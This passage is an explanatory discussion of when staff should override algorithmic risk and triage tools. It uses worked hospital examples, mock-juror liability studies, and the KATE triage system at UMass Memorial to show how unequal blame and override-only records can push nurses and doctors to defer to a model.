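Lobna Hemid's case shows the harm that the second kind of acceptance can do. In 2022 VioGén rated her at low risk, the police in Madrid accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection, according to a newspaper report archived in the AI Incident Database. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. One death can't show that the police should override low scores more often, since some women at truly low risk will still be attacked. But Gemma Galdon, the head of Eticas, told The Markup that without independent audits the ministry can't confidently call such a death an exception. Most published evaluations have been fairly positive, but critics object that the researchers who conducted them work on the tool with the government.

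An auditor would want to compare how often women suffered another attack when officers left them at low risk and when officers raised their scores. These figures could still mislead, because if an officer raises a woman's score and the alarm button deters her attacker, the record will show no new attack and the officer will appear to have been too cautious.

### Judging upgrades and downgrades separately

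A hospital has better data for judging overrides than the police have, if it keeps both the level the model proposed and the final level. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into urgent and not urgent, nurses change 70 of its proposals, and staff later establish which patients needed critical care.

| Model's proposal and nurse's decision | Patients | Needed critical care | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
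| Not urgent, accepted | 760 | 15 | 2% |
| Not urgent, upgraded | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Urgent, accepted | 170 | 51 | 30% |
| Urgent, downgraded | 30 | 4 | 13% |

Counting correct overrides is a misleading way to judge whether overriding the model improves triage. Only 6 of the 40 upgrades went to patients who needed critical care, while 26 of the 30 downgrades went to patients who didn't. By this count, the nurses were right in 46 per cent of the 70 overrides, and they look poor at upgrading and excellent at downgrading.

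The two kinds of mistake don't cost the same, however. Suppose the hospital considers it ten times as bad to leave a critically ill patient waiting as to rush a patient who could have waited. The upgrades then gained 60 units of benefit (6 × 10) and cost 34, so they were worthwhile. The downgrades gained 26 and cost 40 (4 × 10), so they did more harm than good. In general, with a cost ratio of *k* to 1, a patient belongs in the urgent group if his risk exceeds

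1 / (k + 1)

For a ratio of ten, the threshold is about 9 per cent. The upgraded patients, at 15 per cent, and the downgraded patients, at 13 per cent, were all above it and belonged in the urgent group, so the nurses should not have downgraded any of them.

Patients whom nurses downgraded from urgent were less than half as likely to need critical care as those whose urgent rating nurses left unchanged, so the nurses had picked out the less sick patients in the urgent group. Judged by that comparison alone, the downgrades would have looked justified, but the downgraded patients were still more than six times as likely to need critical care as the patients they joined in the slow queue. A hospital that found this pattern could let nurses upgrade patients on their own judgment and ask for a second opinion before a downgrade.

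With only 4 critically ill patients among the downgrades, chance could easily produce or hide such a difference. A hospital would need many months of records before it changed a rule. It would also need to choose outcomes that prompt care can't prevent. Death is a poor choice, because an upgrade that saves a patient's life would then count as unnecessary. A final diagnosis that required immediate treatment is better, since it stays in the record however well the treatment worked. The hospital would also have to trace the patients who went home from the slow queue, or it would miss those who fell ill elsewhere.

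### Reading a low override rate

Many organisations count overrides without following up the outcomes. A low override rate may mean that the model is good, that staff defer to it, or that overriding is too much trouble. Suppose nurses at three hospitals override 5 per cent of the levels the model proposes. To find out why, each hospital asks nurses for their own level before they see the model's, and later tries a simpler override form for a month.

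| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first level differed from the model's | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Overrides with the usual form | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Overrides with a one-click form | 5% | 5% | 15% |

At hospital A, nurses and the model mostly assign the same triage level independently. At hospital B, nurses often disagree with the model at first and then accept its level, even when overriding is easy. That may be sensible if the model is usually right in those cases, which the hospital can check from the outcomes. At hospital C, the form kept nurses from making overrides they wanted to make.

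Override forms commonly require a reason. The Canadian software eTRIAGE let nurses override its score and provide an explanation such as "impression of higher acuity", according to *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*. These explanations help a hospital find out what its tool lacks, but a nurse with a full waiting room can avoid typing one by accepting the score.

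Override rates can also change while the model stays the same. US immigration officers use a tool that recommends whether to detain people, and they must type an explanation when they depart from its recommendation. *The Human Factor* reports that their override rate moved with the electoral cycle in 2012 and 2016, although the tool's version did not change during either year. A manager who took a rise in overrides as a sign of a failing model would have misidentified the cause.

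Override rates are more useful when broken down by type of case. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, staff used a version of the South African Triage Scale to make 1,010 assessments of 30 written cases. They raised the urgency level by hand in 19.7 per cent of assessments, ranging from 0 for some cases to 72.7 per cent for another. When nearly three-quarters of staff independently reject the same result, the scale probably leaves out something they can all see, and its designers can look for it. But the final ratings for the five cases that staff raised most often were spread over at least three urgency levels, so staff could tell that the scale was wrong about these patients without agreeing on how urgent they were.

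## Who is blamed when staff follow or override the model

A nurse deciding whether to override a triage model may consider what will happen to her if she is wrong. If her managers, the patient's family or a jury would judge a mistaken override more harshly than a mistaken agreement, she has a reason to accept a triage level she doubts. Patients could then be harmed even when the nurse had the time, information and authority to correct the model.

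### Four cases with unequal blame

Suppose there are only two urgency levels, and the nurse either follows the model's proposal or overrides it.

| | The model was right | The model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse follows it | The patient gets suitable care and nobody asks about the decision | The patient may come to harm, but the nurse can point to the recommendation |
| Nurse overrides it | The patient may come to harm, and the record shows a correct recommendation that she rejected | The patient gets suitable care, and few people learn that she prevented a mistake |

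Complaints and lawsuits mostly arise when staff follow the model's wrong advice or override its correct advice. Hospitals keep a nurse at the desk so that she can override wrong advice, but she seldom gets credit for doing so. If she moves a patient from level 4 to level 2 and he recovers after prompt treatment, nobody can see what would have happened if he had waited.

Let *p* be the nurse's estimate of the probability that the model is wrong about this patient. Let *F* be the chance that people blame her if she follows wrong advice, and *O* the chance that they blame her if she overrides right advice. Following the model carries a risk of blame of p × F, and overriding it carries a risk of (1 − p) × O. Overriding is therefore safer for her only if

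p > O / (O + F)

If *O* and *F* are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the nurse protects herself by choosing the level more likely to be right. If people blame her three times as often for a mistaken override as for wrongly following the model, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. A nurse who is 60 or 70 per cent sure that the model is wrong would then protect herself by following it.

A nurse who overrides the model is more exposed to blame when she lowers a patient's priority than when she raises it. If she downgrades a patient the model rated urgent and he deteriorates, the record will show that she dismissed a warning. If she upgrades a patient who could have waited, other people wait longer but can't trace the delay to her. A nurse who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore accept every urgent rating and upgrade anyone she felt unsure about.

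This defensive escalation harms the sickest patients as well as the healthier ones. In the earlier example of 100 patients all waiting at once, the 20 flagged patients had an average place of 10.5 in the queue. If nurses added 20 more patients to the urgent group, in no particular order, the group's average place would be 20.5. The 8 flagged patients who were in danger would wait behind ten more people on average.

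Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, feared legal trouble if their assessment differed from a tool's, for instance when the tool had flagged a patient as a suicide risk. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

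Experiments with mock jurors suggest how large *O* and *F* might be. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other a radiologist who had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system that had read the same scan.

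The results for the brain bleed were as follows.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and its all-clear results are wrong at a stated rate | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. People judged him much more harshly when the AI had contradicted him than when it had made the same mistake. The AI's agreement may also have softened their judgment slightly compared with no AI, but if the five groups were about equal in size, that 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

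With these figures as rough values for *O* and *F*, the threshold is 75 / (75 + 50), or 60 per cent. A radiologist who wanted to avoid losing a lawsuit would defer to the AI unless she was at least 60 per cent sure it was wrong. The risk of losing a lawsuit therefore gives her a modest incentive to defer.

Some of the extra blame may be fair, because a flag gives a radiologist more reason to look again. How much more reason depends on how often the flags are false, which most people don't know. Bernstein thinks participants tended to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and says they had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted the AI once they knew its error rates.

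A hospital defending a nurse would need to give the jury the error rate that matches her decision. If she accepted the absence of a flag, the relevant rate in the example of 100 arrivals is 2.5 per cent, because 2 of the 80 unflagged patients deteriorated. If she dismissed a flag, it is 60 per cent, because 12 of the 20 flags were false alarms. Neither rate would excuse her if she had not looked at the patient.

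In a follow-up published in March 2026, the same team tested whether a radiologist is blamed less if he examines the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, he read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. He missed the bleed in both. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when he read it twice.

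The two-reading result suggests that asking staff to judge a case before seeing the model's output could protect them from blame as well as reduce automation bias. But they may not deserve that protection if the first reading is only a quick glance to satisfy a rule. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

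Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have reasons to avoid disagreeing with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects that patients will go through unnecessary follow-up tests as a result, and that everyone who pays for health care will pay more. Neither experiment measured this, because both covered only missed illness. A radiologist who orders a needless scan after a false alarm is much less likely to end up in court than one who misses an illness.

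### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

Before these experiments, some lawyers expected the law to discourage doctors from following AI. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes legal scholars who argued that doctors are safest if they use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Doctors are hard to sue when they give standard care, so they take a risk if they depart from it on an AI's advice.

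In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a physician who followed or overrode an AI system's advice. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used the system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

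*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. A court-appointed medical expert's opinion often decides the case in Germany, so the German sample included physicians as well as members of the public. The table gives the average ratings.

| Dose given and the AI's advice | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
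|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all four samples, people rated a physician who followed the AI's wrong advice above one who gave the same dose against its correct advice. In the first study, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. So ratings depended more on whether the physician followed the AI than on whether the dose was standard.

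In the second US sample, the AI's support was worth 0.42 points, only about a third as much as before, and the standard dose was worth 0.29. The pattern was the same, and Tacconelli and colleagues treat this as a successful replication. Attitudes to AI may have changed over three years, or the wording of the question may have made a difference. Among German adults the advantage of agreeing with the AI was smaller still, at 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one.

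Participants also gave ratings, not verdicts, and nearly all the averages are above 4, the middle of the scale. They mostly thought a reasonable physician could have made the decision, even after it had harmed the patient. The exception was the physician in the first study who gave the unusual dose although the AI had recommended the standard one.

By these results, a triage nurse is best protected when the model's level agrees with the triage handbook and she follows both. If the handbook points to level 2 and the model proposes level 4, she can't follow both. Tobia and colleagues concluded that a physician who receives unusual advice doesn't necessarily protect herself by rejecting it, and the same may be true of a nurse. But a chemotherapy dose is a considered decision about one patient, and neither study tested judgements made in two minutes with a queue waiting.

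### Mock jurors and real courts

All these participants gave opinions about invented cases. In a real trial, jurors would hear experts for each side, one of whom might explain how often the AI is wrong. Tobia and colleagues also point out that only a fraction of malpractice claims reach a jury. Their results could still influence the other claims, because both sides consider what a jury would probably decide when they negotiate a settlement.

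There are few real decisions to compare with the survey results. Tacconelli and colleagues say that there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study, and Penn State notes that most malpractice claims end in settlements outside the public record. Of the court rulings described earlier, *Loomis* concerned a prison sentence and *SCHUFA* concerned data protection. Neither court had to decide whether a clinician was negligent when she followed or overrode a model. A hospital lawyer who tells nurses that the law favours following the model would therefore be relying on surveys.

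The experiments also measure blame only after harm has occurred, whereas a nurse's risk depends on how likely the harm is as well. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that the model is wrong, and the figures from the brain-bleed case apply. Her risk of losing a lawsuit is 0.8 × 50, or 40 per cent, if she follows the model and 0.2 × 75, or 15 per cent, if she overrides it. Unequal blame distorts her choice when she is unsure, but when she has clear evidence against the model, overriding it is safer for both her and the patient.

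### When the public blames the hospital

People may blame a doctor less, and the hospital more, when the doctor agreed with an AI system. Cambridge Judge Business School describes two studies by Choi, Kim and colleagues, published in 2026. The first compared reactions to medical accidents that involved an AI system, a human doctor or both. When AI was involved, people held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to consider legal action than when only a doctor was involved.

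The second study varied how involved the doctor was when working with the AI. At the lowest level, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited oversight role. At the middle level, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's result. At the highest level, the doctor made an independent assessment and took the AI's result into account. Participants attributed significantly less responsibility to the hospital at the highest level and were less inclined to complain.

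People seem to distinguish between a doctor who examines the patient and one who checks the software's work. Many triage tools allow staff only to check the software's work. If a hospital tells staff to examine only flagged patients, people may give it little credit for having a person involved, and the evidence about missed cases supports that judgment.

The Cambridge account suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is reasonable if the collaboration is real. The Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, describes the oversight that reassures people as "visible and meaningful". But oversight could be visible without being meaningful if a hospital advertised its nurses' involvement and gave them no time to examine anyone. That would recreate Elish's moral crumple zone, where a person with little control absorbs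 the blame. The reported results concern the hospital's responsibility, so they don't show whether blame fell overall or moved to the doctor.

### Whether explanations shift responsibility to the AI

Staff's own view of who is responsible may also affect how carefully they check the model's output. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors. Case-level explanations might encourage this feeling, because a tool that gives reasons can seem more like a colleague who has made a decision.

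*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, tested the idea in 2025 with 200 online participants. For each of twelve used cars, participants judged whether it was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Of the 200, 102 also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and gave participants no feedback on their performance. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

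Over the twelve tasks, participants replaced an average of about one correct answer with a wrong one from the AI. Those who held the AI more responsible or thought it more competent made this mistake more often. People who found the AI transparent tended to hold it responsible and think it competent. But after the researchers adjusted for these two links, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer such mistakes. The researchers conclude that explanations help people see errors but also encourage them to hand over responsibility.

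The experiment supports only part of that chain. The researchers randomly assigned who received explanations, and those who did found the AI more transparent. But the researchers did not assign feelings of responsibility, and receiving explanations correlated only weakly with holding the AI responsible (0.10) and with giving up correct answers (about the same). In a sample of 200, correlations that small could easily be due to chance.

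Participants rated the AI's responsibility after they had finished, so following the AI may have led them to call it responsible, rather than the other way round. One statement they rated described the outcome as the "responsibility (contribution)" of the AI. Somebody who had just changed several answers to match the AI's could agree with this as a description of what had happened. The stakes were also low, and a nurse who could lose her licence may be less willing to hand over responsibility.

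### What UMass Memorial told its nurses

Hospitals can decide what their managers will punish, even though they can't control what juries think. UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts has used a triage tool called KATE since February 2023. According to Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*, the nurse first chooses a level on the Emergency Severity Index while KATE reads the patient's records. An alert appears only if KATE arrives at a different level. The alert might flag a weakened immune system in a patient with a fever, or a recorded heart rate of 18 that is probably the breathing rate entered in the wrong box.

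Nurses feared that managers would use KATE, the triage tool, to penalise mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul* reports that UMass Memorial involved union representatives early. According to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, managers worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local bargaining committee to reiterate that nurses have the final say and won't get into trouble for overriding KATE. These accounts rely on Ken Shanahan, the manager who introduced the tool, and none quotes a written agreement.

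The assurance covers the employer's part of *O*, the blame for overriding correct advice. It can't bind a jury or a licensing board. It also doesn't cover a nurse who follows wrong advice. Suppose she correctly chooses level 2, KATE proposes level 3 and she changes her answer. If the patient deteriorates, the record will show that she abandoned a correct decision. Under a fuller assurance, the employer would judge the nurse on whether she had considered the evidence in front of her, both when she follows advice and when she overrides it.

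Staff could become more deferential to the model because of stories they hear, even if a promise not to punish them is always kept. Shanahan told TechTarget about a nurse who disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was, and who saw the patient have a seizure about 20 minutes later. He says that nurses were "definitely sold at that point". Colleagues will remember this story of a nurse overriding correct advice, but when a nurse protects a patient by ignoring a wrong alert, nothing happens that they would talk about.

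The hospital says that the share of patients given the correct level rose from 55 per cent to 65 per cent or more. That comparison has no control group, so it can't show whether the assurance contributed. On those figures, up to 35 per cent of patients were still given the wrong level. KATE gives no alert when it agrees with the nurse, so it would not have flagged any mistake they both made.

National Nurses United, a US union, says nurses have a right to override decisions made by AI. In its 2024 survey of 2,300 members, reported by Healthcare Brew, 29 per cent of respondents said they could not override automated reports with their own judgement. The union campaigns on the issue, and members with complaints may have been more likely to respond. In April 2026, a California Assembly committee considered a bill that would forbid employers to retaliate against care workers who use their professional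 judgement to override a tool's output, or ask to. The bill would also require health care organisations to give staff certain information about the tools they use (California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *AB 2575*, 2026).

### What a decision record should contain

Even without any threat of punishment, rules can discourage overrides by requiring extra steps that agreement doesn't. The immigration officers mentioned earlier must type an explanation when they depart from their tool's recommendation, and Allegheny's call workers need a supervisor's approval to set aside a top score. Such rules make sense if overrides are usually mistakes, but they slow workers down just when they have noticed something wrong.

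They also mislead managers. Suppose a model with two urgency levels is wrong about 200 of 1,000 patients. Nurses override it 100 times, correctly in 60 cases and wrongly in 40.

| | Right | Wrong | In an override-only log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse overrode the model | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Nurse followed the model | 760 | 140 | No |

Overrides reduced the total number of mistakes from 200 to 180, but a manager who reads the log will find that two in five overrides were mistakes and may tell nurses to override less. The log omits 140 of the 180 mistakes, which nurses made by following the model. A nurse who overrides also leaves a signed statement that a lawyer could later use against her, while a nurse who clicks "accept" leaves almost nothing to question.

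A useful record covers both choices in the same way. Software can fill in most of it.

| What to record | What it helps a reviewer establish |
|---|---|
| The nurse's own level, before she sees the model's | Whether the model changed her mind |
| The model's level, its version and any reasons on the screen | What she knew about the recommendation |
| The final level, the time and who approved it | Whether she or a supervisor made the decision |
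| What she saw or heard that the model lacked | Whether she had evidence for or against it |
| How many patients and staff were present | Whether she had time to do better |
| The patient's later diagnosis | Whether the final level was right |

The first entry matters most because, without it, a reviewer can't tell whether a nurse independently agreed with the model or abandoned a correct judgement to follow it. KATE already records this information, since the nurse assigns a level before any alert appears. A tool that displays its own level first would need an extra step to capture it.

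The patient's outcome should be added to the record later, and the reviewer should see it only after deciding whether the nurse's choice was reasonable given what the nurse knew at the time. A reviewer who already knows that the patient died will find it hard not to think the signs were obvious.

The nurse has to supply only the evidence that the model lacked, so the hospital must decide when to ask her for it. Matschak and colleagues suggest asking people to justify accepting an AI's reasons when this changes their first judgement. This reverses the usual rule, which asks staff to justify overrides, and focuses on the decisions where wrong advice can do damage. If nurses changed their level to match the model's for 10 patients in every 100, and each explanation took 20 seconds, this would add just over 3 minutes of work per 100 patients.

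That rule still misses cases where the nurse's level matched the model's from the start. A hospital could randomly select a few of these before anyone knows the outcome and ask for the same short note it requires for an override. With 5 overrides and 5 sampled agreements per 100 patients, at 20 seconds each, the notes would again take about 3 minutes. Each override would still take longer than most agreements, but nurses could no longer count on avoiding questions by accepting the model's level.

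In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard stressed that doctors who use AI should keep careful records. A good record protects a nurse who examined the patient and had a sound reason for following or overriding the model. It also shows when a nurse didn't examine the patient, and when the hospital had given her 40 patients and no time to examine them.
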